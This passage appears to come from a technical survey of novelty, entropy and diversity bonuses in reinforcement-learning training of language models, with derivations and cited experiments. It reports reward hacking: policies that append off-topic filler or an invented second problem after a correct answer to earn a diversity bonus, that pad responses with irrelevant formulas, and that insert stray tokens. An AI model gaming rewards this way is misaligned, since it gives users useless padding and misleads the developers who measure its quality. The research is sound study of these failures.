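π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 − λ/β) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Slocum and colleagues derive an optimum of the same form by giving entropy and cross-entropy separate weights. A surprisal bonus lowers the weight on cross-entropy without changing the weight on entropy. At λ = β, the reference model drops out, and responses of equal quality become equally likely. When λ > β, the exponent on the reference model's probability is negative, so the optimum favours text that is unlikely under that model.

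Noise can dominate the output well before λ reaches β. At λ = β, with β = 0.05 and Δr = 1, each good string is about 485 million times as likely as each noisy one, but noisy strings outnumber good ones by 10³⁴⁰ to one, so practically all the output is noise.

Under the earlier assumptions of 100 tokens, with 3 nats per token for good text and 15 for random tokens, the crossover point is λ = 0.37β. In natural logarithms, noise gains 782 because there are more noise strings than good texts. It loses 1,200 × (1 − λ/β) from the reference model and 20 from its lower quality, and at the crossover these losses equal the gain.

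Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a ratio of weights equivalent to λ = 0.5β, which is past the crossover. The model wrote more varied stories than one with ordinary preference training, and far fewer non-words than that model did when sampled at a higher temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities. Quality began to fall at higher ratios. They trained on a fixed set of human preference pairs, so the model never earned a reward for sampling random strings, whereas reinforcement learning with a surprisal bonus rewards such strings if the policy samples them.

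GX-Chen and colleagues deliberately set λ = β. Their method adds this bonus, up to a constant, only to responses above a quality threshold. All responses above the threshold therefore become equally likely, and noise below it gets no bonus.

Bonuses that average surprisal over the tokens need a larger λ to cancel the penalty. For a response of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so λ must be 100β. The bonus in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* averages only the 100 most surprising tokens. Its responses are about 25,000 tokens long, and most of those tokens are predictable, so an average over all of them hardly differs between responses. Using the top 100 makes the differences 10 to 15 times as large. It also means that 0.4% of the text determines the score, though only correct answers receive the bonus.

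### Four responses under each bonus

Suppose the prompt asks for one tip for falling asleep, and the comparison set holds one earlier response, "Avoid coffee after lunch." The policy now produces four more:

- **Good:** "Keep the bedroom cool and dark."
- **Paraphrase:** "Do not drink coffee in the afternoon."
- **Off-topic:** "An octopus has three hearts."
- **Random:** "plinth 47 oso vel gradient teacup"

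Their assumed quality rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives their scores under eight bonuses. One is the leverage score in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which is high when a response's internal representation points in a direction that few others share. The prediction error comes from random network distillation on the language model's internal states, as in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. The visit counts and word pairs are exact, and the test of meaning assumes a classifier that makes no mistakes. The other scores are illustrative. The last column gives the λ above which, without a KL penalty, the random tokens have a higher total than the good answer.

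| Bonus | Good | Paraphrase | Off-topic | Random | Random wins above λ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact visit count, 1/√N | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| Share of new word pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| Different meaning (1 or 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | never |
| Surprisal per token, reference model | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 15 | 0.06 |
| Average token entropy | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 0.15 |
| Distance to nearest embedding | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
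| Leverage score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Prediction error | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.33 |

The bonuses are in different units, so the thresholds can't be compared across rows, and the order of the scores matters more. Every bonus scores the random tokens at least as high as the good answer, and five score them highest. The measures based on meaning or internal representations correctly classify the paraphrase as old, which is a good reason to prefer them, but this doesn't lower the score of nonsense.

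Under embedding distance, the off-topic sentence overtakes the good answer at λ = 1.2, before the random tokens do. It is almost as far from the earlier response as they are, and it loses less quality. A KL penalty would widen its lead over the random tokens, because a fluent sentence about octopuses has unlikely tokens mainly at the start, while every random token adds to the penalty.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, try to reward novelty and relevance together. Their score is

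λ_v · log p(x | y) − λ_o · log p(y | x)

The first term is high when the prompt would be easy to guess from the response, as it would be from a tip about bedrooms but not from six random tokens. The second term is the response's surprisal given the prompt. With equal weights, which the paper uses as an example, Bayes' rule turns the score into a multiple of log p(x) − log p(y), where x is the prompt and y is the response. Since p(x) is the same for every response, the score ranks responses by how unlikely they are without the prompt, and the random tokens score highest.

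A larger λ_v helps only up to a point, because a response can gain at most the prompt's own surprisal by making the prompt easier to guess, while each further random token adds to the originality term. Franceschelli and Musolesi average both terms per token and rescale them separately. This stops the score from growing with length, and the cancellation is no longer exact. They report gains in both value and originality on poetry and mathematics.

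## Rare tokens, rising entropy and mixed languages

The calculations so far compared whole responses, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so noise can enter as a single out-of-place word in an otherwise sensible sentence. An entropy bonus makes this more likely because it rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens, whichever tokens they are.

### How one odd token leads to others

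A language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Differentiating the entropy H with respect to the score of token a gives

∂H/∂z_a = π_a · (−log π_a − H)

The bracketed term is the token's surprisal minus the average surprisal. An entropy bonus therefore raises the score of every token that is more surprising than average and lowers the rest. When the policy is fairly sure of the next token, the bonus lowers that token's score and raises the scores of almost all the others, whether or not they make sense.

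*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) attributes the problem to the logarithm, which becomes very large in magnitude for probabilities near zero. The factor π_a damps this effect for any single token, so the danger comes mainly from the number of rare tokens. If a policy with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens puts all its probability on one token, moving 1% of it to one sensible alternative adds 0.056 nats of entropy, whereas spreading that 1% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary adds 0.175. Five equally likely sensible tokens would give an entropy of 1.6 nats, but the maximum is 11.9, so the policy can earn most of the available bonus only by making nonsense likely.

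Even when the chance of sampling an invalid token is small at each step, a long response is likely to contain one. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, write the chance that a response of T tokens contains no invalid token as (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the total probability of invalid tokens at each step. If ε is 0.1%, that chance is about 90% for 100 tokens, as in the earlier example, but 60% for 512 tokens and 1.7% for 4,096.

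This formula treats the errors as independent, which probably understates their number. A language model cannot delete a token the way an agent can walk away from a television, and every later prediction depends on that token. An odd token makes the context unlike ordinary text, so the next prediction may be less certain and another odd token more likely. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, suggest that early jumps in entropy set off such a chain reaction.

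Odd tokens could accumulate quickly if each one makes later ones more likely. In a simple model, the chance of an odd token starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points for each odd token already in the response. The expected number of odd tokens after T tokens is then 1.001^T − 1. That is 1.7 after 1,000 tokens and 59 after 4,096, compared with 1 and 4 if the chance stayed at 0.1%.

Many researchers add an entropy bonus at each position directly to the training objective, which flattens the token distribution at that position. If they instead add the entropy of the whole response to its reward, training also reinforces an odd early token for the uncertainty in the tokens that follow.

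### Entropy growing out of control

Researchers usually add an entropy bonus to prevent entropy collapse, in which the policy settles too early on nearly identical responses. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that noise swamps the learning signal. It warns that techniques for preventing collapse can cause explosion.

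Jiang and colleagues deliberately caused an entropy explosion by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with an entropy bonus weighted at 0.005. The explosion occurred at step 40. A weight of 0.001 did not cause one. They then gave a competition problem to the original model and to the model from step 40. The original model gave nearly all the probability for its first token to a few meaningful candidates. The step-40 model's distribution was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top.

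In the original model, only a few positions had high entropy, often words such as "Then" that set the direction of the reasoning. In the trained model, entropy was high almost everywhere and the text was largely meaningless. Even when entropy didn't explode, the entropy bonus brought little benefit. In Jiang and colleagues' main comparison on five mathematics benchmarks, a model trained with an ordinary entropy bonus averaged 44.5% accuracy, compared with 44.2% without one.

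Huang, Lu and colleagues tested the effect of output length by changing the maximum number of tokens that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, could produce. On MATH, a set of competition problems, weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens. At limits of 4,096 and above, every weight they tried reduced accuracy.

The damage was greater on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, the two small weights helped, but a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30.0 percentage points. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same weight lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero. Longer limits also improved accuracy without the bonus, which may have left less for the bonus to add, but this can't explain such a large fall.

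A bonus weight that is safe on one dataset may fail on another. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same bonus weight. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data contained only mathematics, but exploded when the data also included code. The developers had better results from adjusting how far a single update could raise a token's probability.

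Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 in one run and exploded in two later versions, which the book calls the entropy-explosion trap. This is one practitioner's experience, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons.

Higher entropy does not always mean more varied reasoning. In a run that *Quantile Advantage Estimation* examines, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" were common early in training. By steps 80 to 200, rigid patterns built around "so" and "let" had replaced them, which the paper describes as consistent with entropy explosion.

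### Separating useful rare tokens from noise

Suppressing every unlikely token would also suppress useful words such as "wait" and "perhaps". In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) call these words reasoning sparks because they often start a new line of reasoning. For comparison, the researchers chose five tokens they considered irrelevant to mathematical reasoning: "cost", "fine", "balanced", "ere" and "trans". When such tokens appear at low probability, the researchers call them noise.

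Under plain GRPO, the policy gradually stopped sampling the sparks at low probability. It still wrote "wait", but mostly where it already gave the word a high probability. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.002 largely failed to restore the low-probability sparks, and it made the irrelevant tokens more common. It also produced some instances of "wait" at positions where the entropy exceeded 10. The maximum for a vocabulary of this size is about 11.9, so the policy was choosing almost at random at those positions, and "wait" there is weak evidence of a deliberate change of course.

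Huang, Xu and colleagues separate sparks from noise by probability. Among the 64 most likely next tokens at each position, they examined those with a probability below 0.1. Sparks had a higher average probability than irrelevant tokens throughout training, though the researchers accept that no threshold can separate the two groups perfectly. Entropy was less useful, because the tokens with the highest entropy were often "sqrt", "times" or line breaks, whereas those with the lowest probability included "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps".

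Their method, low-probability regularisation, starts by filtering the policy's next-token distribution. It discards every token whose probability is at most 2% of the likeliest token's. Suppose "so" has a probability of 0.90, "let" 0.05 and "wait" 0.03, with the remaining 0.02 scattered over thousands of other tokens. The threshold is 0.018, so only the three words remain. The method rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which raises "wait" to 0.0306. If the likeliest token had a probability of only 0.2, the threshold would fall to 0.004, so the filter can keep more alternatives when the policy is unsure.

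The filtered distribution, π_proxy, then serves as a soft target. The method adds the penalty KL(π_proxy ‖ π) at a position only if the sampled token meets three conditions:

- Its probability is among the lowest in the training batch (the lowest 0.5% for the larger model in the experiments and 1% for the smaller one).
- It passed the filter.
- It belongs to a response with a negative advantage, so training would otherwise make it less likely.

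This penalty reverses the order of the two distributions in the usual KL penalty. It becomes large when the policy almost eliminates a token that the filter kept, but it doesn't require the policy to match the target exactly. Training on a failed solution that contains "wait" is therefore less likely to make the policy stop using the word.

The researchers trained two base models on mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for on-policy training, in which each batch of responses comes from the current policy and is used for one update.

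| Training method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 23.32% | 50.40% |
| Plain GRPO | 48.56% | 57.43% |
| Updates only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 50.73% | 57.51% |
| Low-probability regularisation | 52.54% | 60.17% |

These are each method's best scores at any point in training, so the larger model's 23.32% is not just the result of testing it after a collapse. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, that model scored 3.75% with the entropy bonus and 28.54% without it.

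With the new method, the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps, using 81,204 GPU-hours, without a collapse. But the method's lead depended on training on-policy. When they made eight updates from each batch, it scored 50.60% on the larger model and 57.08% on the smaller one, slightly below the best competing methods at 51.49% and 57.29%.

The strongest evidence that noise causes the damage is that accuracy collapsed and entropy exploded when the researchers removed the filter on the smaller model. A fixed threshold of 0.02 worked less well than the relative threshold but still beat plain GRPO. When the researchers protected the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy instead of the least likely tokens, entropy rose briefly and then collapsed, and accuracy did not improve.

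The filter still measures only how likely a token is, and an unlikely token isn't necessarily meaningless. In a worked example from the paper, the discarded tokens include "We", "also" and "that". "Cost" would also make sense in a problem about prices. Perplexity filters, which reject text to which a model assigns too low a probability, have the same problem.

### Gibberish beside correct reasoning

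Odd tokens do not always lower accuracy. One group of researchers studied what makes a model's written reasoning hard to read. They used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. These models had already learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. In some runs they raised the sampling temperature, and in some they also added the entropy of the whole response to its reward, with a weight of 0.005.

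On primary-school word problems, combining the bonus with a temperature of 1.5 led several runs to produce more and more strange tokens, while accuracy rose or stayed the same. The tokens included "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and fragments of Chinese in otherwise English reasoning. The coherent passages still contained the whole solution, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore the rest. The researchers saw little or no gibberish without the bonus or at a temperature of 1.3.

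This suggests that a single bad token need not ruin a response, at least on easy problems. It also seems to be good evidence that the entropy bonus caused the nonsense, but results on a larger and more varied set of mathematics problems complicate that explanation. On those problems, training at a temperature of 1.5 without the bonus eventually produced nonsense too, and some of it remained when the researchers sampled the trained model at the normal temperature of 1. They could not explain why the bonus seemed necessary to produce nonsense on one dataset but not on the other.

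Temperature can have this effect because it raises every probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results. Suppose one token is almost certain and 100,000 others have a probability of one in a billion each. Together, the others make up 0.01% of samples at a temperature of 1 and 9% at 1.5, where each is about a millionth as likely as the top token. A policy can learn to counteract this by sharpening its distribution, and the researchers suspect that theirs did.

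The most common strange tokens were the same in several runs with different random seeds. A policy sampling uniformly from its whole vocabulary would not keep favouring the same few words. Repeating a fixed set of words also becomes predictable, so it cannot keep earning an entropy bonus as new random tokens do. Some of the strange tokens may therefore have begun as noise and persisted because they did not stop the model from reaching correct answers.

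The researchers call the raised temperature a somewhat unrealistic training pressure. It corrupts the final response as well as the reasoning, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect on reasoning text. They add that developers seldom combine an entropy bonus with GRPO, because sampling a group of responses already encourages exploration. Both models were small, so the results are weak evidence about how often this would happen when training a large commercial model.

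### Stray tokens without a novelty bonus

A model can also start mixing languages when nothing rewards it for novelty. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports non-English tokens in some stories by a version of Qwen3-4B that was rewarded according to its own judgements of its stories against a fixed checklist. In the paper's example, stray characters interrupt a sentence about a reporter who covers small-town oddities.

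This run produced odd tokens without a novelty bonus, so odd tokens alone do not prove that a novelty bonus caused them. The policy's entropy fell to 73% of its starting value, the opposite of an entropy explosion. Its stories also repeated word sequences more often than the original model's, with a repetition score of 13.58 against 11.51.

The paper classifies the stray tokens as reward hacking. They could spread even if the judge simply did not penalize them, because GRPO applies a response's advantage equally to all its tokens. The paper tested its leverage score only in a separate run, which its analysis of word use does not cover. Language switching also comes up in mode-conditioned training, where developers teach one model to answer in several distinct ways. To attribute stray tokens to a bonus, a developer would need to train the same model with and without the bonus, keeping the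 temperature, data and quality reward the same.

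## Off-topic drift and filler after a correct answer

A policy can also earn a novelty bonus by writing fluent sentences unrelated to the prompt. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe the clearest documented case in *Enhancing Diversity in Large Language Models via Determinantal Point Processes*. While developing a training method called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), they applied it to mathematics problems with an outcome reward, and the policy learned to answer correctly and then continue with unrelated text.

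### Measuring variety as a volume

DQO samples k responses to a prompt, and an encoder turns each one into a vector of length 1. The similarity matrix L contains the dot product of every pair of vectors. Its determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two responses with similarity s,

L = [1, s; s, 1], so det L = 1 − s²

Two responses with the same vector have s = 1 and a determinant of 0. At s = 0.9 the determinant is 0.19, and for unrelated responses, with s = 0, it is 1. The training objective adds the logarithm of the determinant to the quality rewards:

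maximise E[r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, y_k) + α · log det L]

The diversity weight α plays the same role as λ in the earlier formulas. Two identical responses would make the logarithm minus infinity, so Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix I to L. For two responses, the diversity term becomes log(4 − s²), which ranges from 1.10 for identical responses to 1.39 for unrelated ones. To make the updates less noisy, they credit each response only with its own contribution, which is the group's log-determinant minus the log-determinant of the group without that response.

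The determinant has the advantage of penalizing duplicate responses more heavily than average pairwise distance does. If four responses consist of two identical pairs that are unrelated to each other, the average distance is still 0.67 out of 1, but det L is 0. Chen and colleagues asked models 100 times to recommend a city. A model trained with plain GRPO chose Tokyo 97 times. A model trained with average distance as the diversity term named four different cities, and one trained with the determinant named eleven, although seven of those came up only once.

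When α equals the KL weight β, the best policy for the method's original objective samples a group of responses in proportion to the squared volume spanned by their vectors. A response's meaning sets its vector's direction, and the vector's length is scaled by √(π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)), which increases with the quality reward r. Extra text that changes the direction without lowering the quality reward can therefore increase the volume.

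### A correct answer, then something else

The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With the outcome reward, the policy first gave the correct answer to earn the reward, then added random or irrelevant content that raised the diversity term. In one published example, the model solves a problem about coins, then writes about powers of 5.

Adding off-topic text to a correct solution can increase its advantage, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose four correct solutions to the same problem have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. One then gains an unrelated passage of equal length. If the encoder roughly averages the two halves, that response's similarity to the others falls to 0.67. Its diversity bonus is 0.50, compared with 0.30 for each plain solution. All four still receive the full outcome reward, so standard GRPO gives the padded response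 an advantage of +1.73 and each plain solution −0.58. The coefficient α cancels, as λ did in the earlier example, so any positive value gives the same advantages.

In a group of four, one response's bonus can vary only between 0.22 and 0.69. At α = 1, an incorrect response therefore gains at most 0.47 from being more novel, but loses the outcome reward of 1. The highest total goes to a response that is both correct and unlike the others in its group, and adding filler after the answer can make a correct response different without requiring a second way to solve the problem.

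### Why similarity to the prompt did not help

Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response. This should reduce the reward for unrelated filler, because off-topic text moves the response's vector away from the prompt's. The policy instead added a second problem that was superficially related to the first.

The published example starts with a problem about Bobby's breaks. After the answer, the model writes a new problem about how long Bobby walks his dog, which depends on how many meals the dog eats. It repeats the instruction to think step by step and mark the final answer, then solves its own problem by multiplying 2 minutes by 7 meals to get 14.

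The table extends the earlier calculation, assuming that the plain solution and the related problem each have a similarity of 0.8 to the prompt, and that the related problem has a similarity of 0.6 to the solutions. Each response competes with the same three plain solutions.

| Response | Similarity to prompt | Similarity to siblings | Bonus | Bonus × prompt similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
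| Solution plus unrelated passage | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Solution plus related problem | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The unrelated passage earns the most without the multiplier, the related problem earns the most with it, and the plain solution comes last either way. Adding the related problem makes the response more similar to the prompt because it repeats the question's names and format, whereas a solution contains calculations that the question does not. Different values would change the margins, but the weakness is general, because similarity to the prompt measures a shared subject, and a user who asked one question about Bobby doesn't need the answer to another.

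### Why the end of the response is the weak point

An irrelevant passage in the middle of a solution can lead the model to a wrong answer, but one that comes after the answer can't change it. If the outcome reward ignores text after the answer, the policy can write anything there and keep its reward, and training reinforces the filler along with the solution.

Whether filler after a correct answer lowers the reward depends on how the checker finds the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes sample code that looks for boxed answers, a common format in mathematics, and compares the last one with the key. If the policy adds a second problem with its own boxed answer, the code checks that answer instead, and the response may lose its reward. Filler without a box doesn't affect the reward. If the response has no boxes, the code uses the first line labelled as the final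 answer, so even a complete second problem with its own labelled answer would not lower the reward.

Models sometimes add remarks after a correct answer, so researchers often discard the text that follows it. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) describes an evaluation script that finds the phrase introducing the final answer and, for multiple-choice questions, removes everything after the next line break. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, but in a training reward the same rule would let the policy earn a diversity bonus from the text after the answer without lowering its quality score.

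A rule that pays the bonus only for correct answers would not have closed this gap by itself, since the filler followed correct answers.

### Why fluent filler passes tests for gibberish

A perplexity filter would probably accept the problem about Bobby's dog, because its words are ordinary and its sentences are grammatical. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average surprisal of 1 nat, and the filler after it starts with a token of 8 nats, followed by 100 tokens that average 3 nats. The whole response then averages about 2.0 nats, below the 3 nats assumed earlier for ordinary text. The high surprisal where the subject changes hardly affects the average because it comes from a single token.

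The KL penalty can also miss filler. If the policy writes the filler with the same token probabilities as the reference model, those tokens add nothing to the penalty. The policy is penalized only for continuing where the reference model would have stopped. If the reference model stops there 99% of the time and the policy always continues, the added penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23. That is about the penalty for one random token in the earlier calculation, and it stays the same however much fluent text follows.

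The drift may have been even easier to learn than this suggests. The model that Chen and colleagues trained on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is a base model, which developers have not yet trained to answer a user and stop. Base models often continue a text as if it were a list of exercises, and the second problem about Bobby looks like the next exercise in such a list. The diversity term may have only reinforced a habit the model already had, whereas the agent in the maze had to find the television before it could earn any reward from it.

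### Scoring the whole response

Chen and colleagues report that the behaviour disappeared when they replaced the outcome reward with a reward model that scored the complete response. For all their main experiments they used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B, a small reward model, and divided its scores by an observed maximum to put them on a scale similar to that of the diversity term. With this reward, DQO solved 76.3% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt and 91.2% within ten. The same training without the diversity term gave 76.8% and 87.9%.

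They list the need for a reward model as a limitation, because developers often train reasoning models with an outcome reward. A reward model can also give padded responses higher scores. *What to Edit Next* (2026), a paper on a system that suggests edits to images, tested a reward model trained on users' clicks. When the researchers added modifiers to ten suggestions without changing the requested edit, the reward model scored all ten padded versions higher than the originals. Training on its scores alone lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters, again by adding unnecessary modifiers. Scoring the whole response therefore works only if the score falls when the response contains something useless. Skywork's score evidently fell enough when the response included a second mathematics problem, which is much easier to detect than a few unnecessary adjectives.

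### How much diversity the quality reward can balance

The reward model did not make DQO safe at every setting. Chen and colleagues varied γ, the weight of the identity matrix in the diversity term log det(L + γI), using a small Llama model and four responses per prompt on Dolly, a set of general instructions. Quality is the reward model's average score for a single response, which the paper calls pass@1. Distinct-4 is the share of four-word sequences that are unique among ten responses.

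The third column of the table shows the largest difference that the weighted diversity bonus can make to one response in a group of four. These values are calculated from the formula and do not come from the paper.

| α | γ | Largest effect of the bonus | Distinct-4 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 6.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 6.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
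| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 6.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.96 | 3.44 |

At α = 1, cutting γ from 1 to 0.1 raised distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.96 but lowered quality from 6.56 to 3.44. Even the best of ten responses at γ = 0.1 averaged only 6.38, less than a single response at γ = 1. Setting γ to 0.5 increased variety without lowering quality. Quality fell sharply when the bonus could reach about twice the highest scaled quality reward (roughly 1). This fits the threshold derived earlier for when noise earns more reward than good text, but the scores are not enough to tell whether the extra variety was off-topic, incoherent or just badly written.

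The size of the drop is more reliable than the exact scores, because the paper reports a quality of 6.56 for the standard setting (α = 1, γ = 1) in this comparison but 5.92 in its main results.

On GSM8K, the same reduction in γ at α = 1 lowered single-attempt accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3% but raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts from 91.2% to 93.9%. At α = 2, single-attempt accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.5%, while the ten-attempt figure fell only from 92.7% to 91.3%, so a developer who checked only the ten-attempt figure could easily miss the drop in single-attempt accuracy.

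Increasing α while keeping γ at 1 did much less harm. On GSM8K, even with α = 5, the model solved 77.7% of problems on one attempt and 93.3% within ten. On Dolly, raising α from 1 to 2 increased distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.82 and lowered quality from 5.92 to 5.42, a little below the 5.65 from ordinary training. Sampling eight responses instead of four had a similar but smaller effect. Changing the encoder made little difference on either dataset, and the method added almost no training time.

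### Comparison with likelihood and entropy bonuses

Chen and colleagues also compared DQO with two variants of GRPO, one with a bonus for responses that are unlikely under the policy and one with an entropy bonus. The ordinary training in the table is GRPO for GSM8K and PPO for Dolly. PPO is an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the baseline.

| Training method | Dolly, distinct-4 | Dolly, best score of ten | GSM8K, distinct-4 | GSM8K, solved within ten attempts |
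|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.64 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| Likelihood bonus | 0.70 | 8.50 | 0.86 | 80.4% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.75 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| DQO | 0.69 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 91.2% |

The likelihood bonus did about as well as DQO on Dolly. On GSM8K it produced by far the most varied wording, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained the ordinary way, even with ten attempts. The entropy bonus improved results on GSM8K but lowered the average score of a single response on Dolly from 5.65 to 4.71. Chen and colleagues conclude that only DQO achieved high quality and high diversity on both tasks.

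That fairly describes DQO's consistency, but it was not the best method everywhere. On GSM8K, the entropy bonus was slightly more accurate with both one attempt and ten. The researchers took the settings for the two rival bonuses from the papers that introduced them. Since an entropy weight that is safe on one dataset can fail on another, tuning the rivals for Dolly and GSM8K might have narrowed the gap.

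The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge diversity, and it preferred DQO on all four tasks, which also included news summaries and short stories. On Dolly it gave DQO 0.8 and ordinary training 0.4. The reasons it gave included more varied formatting and additional editorial commentary. Some users may want those, but neither necessarily offers a different answer to the instruction.

### Padding under other diversity rewards

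Filler can also appear before the answer or in responses that never reach a correct one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. One of their diversity scores is the share of a response's formulas that appear in none of the other responses to the same prompt, and the other is based on the overlap of word sequences. When they gave the diversity bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell severely. They attribute the length to the policy writing long responses to get a higher bonus.

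Irrelevant formulas can raise the formula score even though it is a proportion and not a count. A response with four formulas, one of them new, scores 25%. Adding twelve irrelevant formulas that no sibling response contains raises the score to 81%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues observe that, on a hard problem, this is considerably easier than finding the correct answer.

A length penalty controlled response length, but accuracy remained poor, so long responses were only part of the problem. Accuracy held up when the researchers restricted the bonus to correct responses. They also capped the bonus and reduced its weight during training, which may help explain why they did not report the kind of filler that Chen and colleagues found after correct answers.

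The paper's proof that its bonus cannot change which policy is best does not hold. It relies on potential-based shaping, in which the agent earns the change in some quantity at each step, so that gains and losses cancel. For the best policy to stay the same, the quantity must have the same value at the end of every response. Here the final value is the diversity of the finished response, which varies between responses. The bonuses therefore add up to that diversity score, which is an ordinary novelty bonus and gives no protection against padding. The experiment with unrestricted bonuses is consistent with this.

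Some rewards encourage a change of subject more directly. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studies groups of language models that tend to converge on the same ideas over many rounds of conversation. The researchers rewarded responses for being far in meaning from the recent conversation, from an early point in it and from what the other models had just written. Measured diversity rose substantially, but the reward had no term for quality or relevance. A model could earn it by abandoning the topic, so the increase alone doesn't show that the models produced new ideas.

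*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that irrelevant, malformed or needlessly wordy responses can exploit a reward for diversity alone. Its reward also scores quality and subtracts penalties for excessive length, answering in the wrong language and faulty formatting. Of these penalties, only the one for length would catch fluent filler, and only if the filler were long.

Not every diversity reward leads to padding. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rewards a model partly for the number of times it marks a change in its line of reasoning. A policy could exploit this by inserting markers where nothing changes, but the method limits the reward for repeated markers. The researchers found that meaning changed more across these markers than at random points in the same responses. Drifting off topic would also change the meaning, so this test cannot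 rule it out. More convincingly, 83% of the markers in a sample coincided with a real change in reasoning.

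## Telling noise from real diversity when measuring a model

A diversity score can rise because a model's outputs contain more distinct ideas or because they contain more nonsense. When Chen and colleagues weakened the identity term in DQO, distinct-4 rose sharply while quality fell by almost half. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes that researchers rarely use diversity scores alone, because more variety can mean lower quality.

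### What common scores give to random text

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number, so repeated phrases lower it. Random tokens almost never repeat a phrase. A sample of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 10,000 pairs, out of 2.5 billion possible pairs. The expected number of repeats is 0.02, so distinct-2 is almost exactly 1, its maximum. Ordinary writing can't reach that because it repeats pairs such as "of the". The share of repeated pairs grows with the length of the text, so distinct-n is only comparable between samples of equal length.

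Self-BLEU measures the overlap between responses. It uses BLEU, a machine translation score based on the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each response against the others and averages the results, so a lower score means more variety. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) explains that identical responses score 1 and completely different ones 0, so random tokens get close to the best possible score. The paper split its samples into the model's own tokens instead of words, because many high-temperature samples contained strings that were not natural language and were not always separated by spaces.

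Using human writing as the target doesn't solve the problem, because unnatural text can match its self-BLEU. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that two sampling methods, temperature sampling and choosing from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, got close to the self-BLEU of human text only at very high settings, which made perplexity unnaturally high. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that n-gram scores follow the temperature more closely than people's judgements of diversity do, and suggests that temperature mostly changes the surface of the text.

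Average embedding distance depends on how the encoder treats noise. In the earlier calculation, good responses were 0.35 apart and noise was 0.95 from everything, so a model that produced only noise would score 0.95. But developers train and test encoders mainly on human writing, and an encoder might place all noise in the same region. Pure noise would then score low, while a mixture of noise and good responses would score high.

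The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates the number of different items in a set. It starts from a matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair of n responses, with 1 on the diagonal. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

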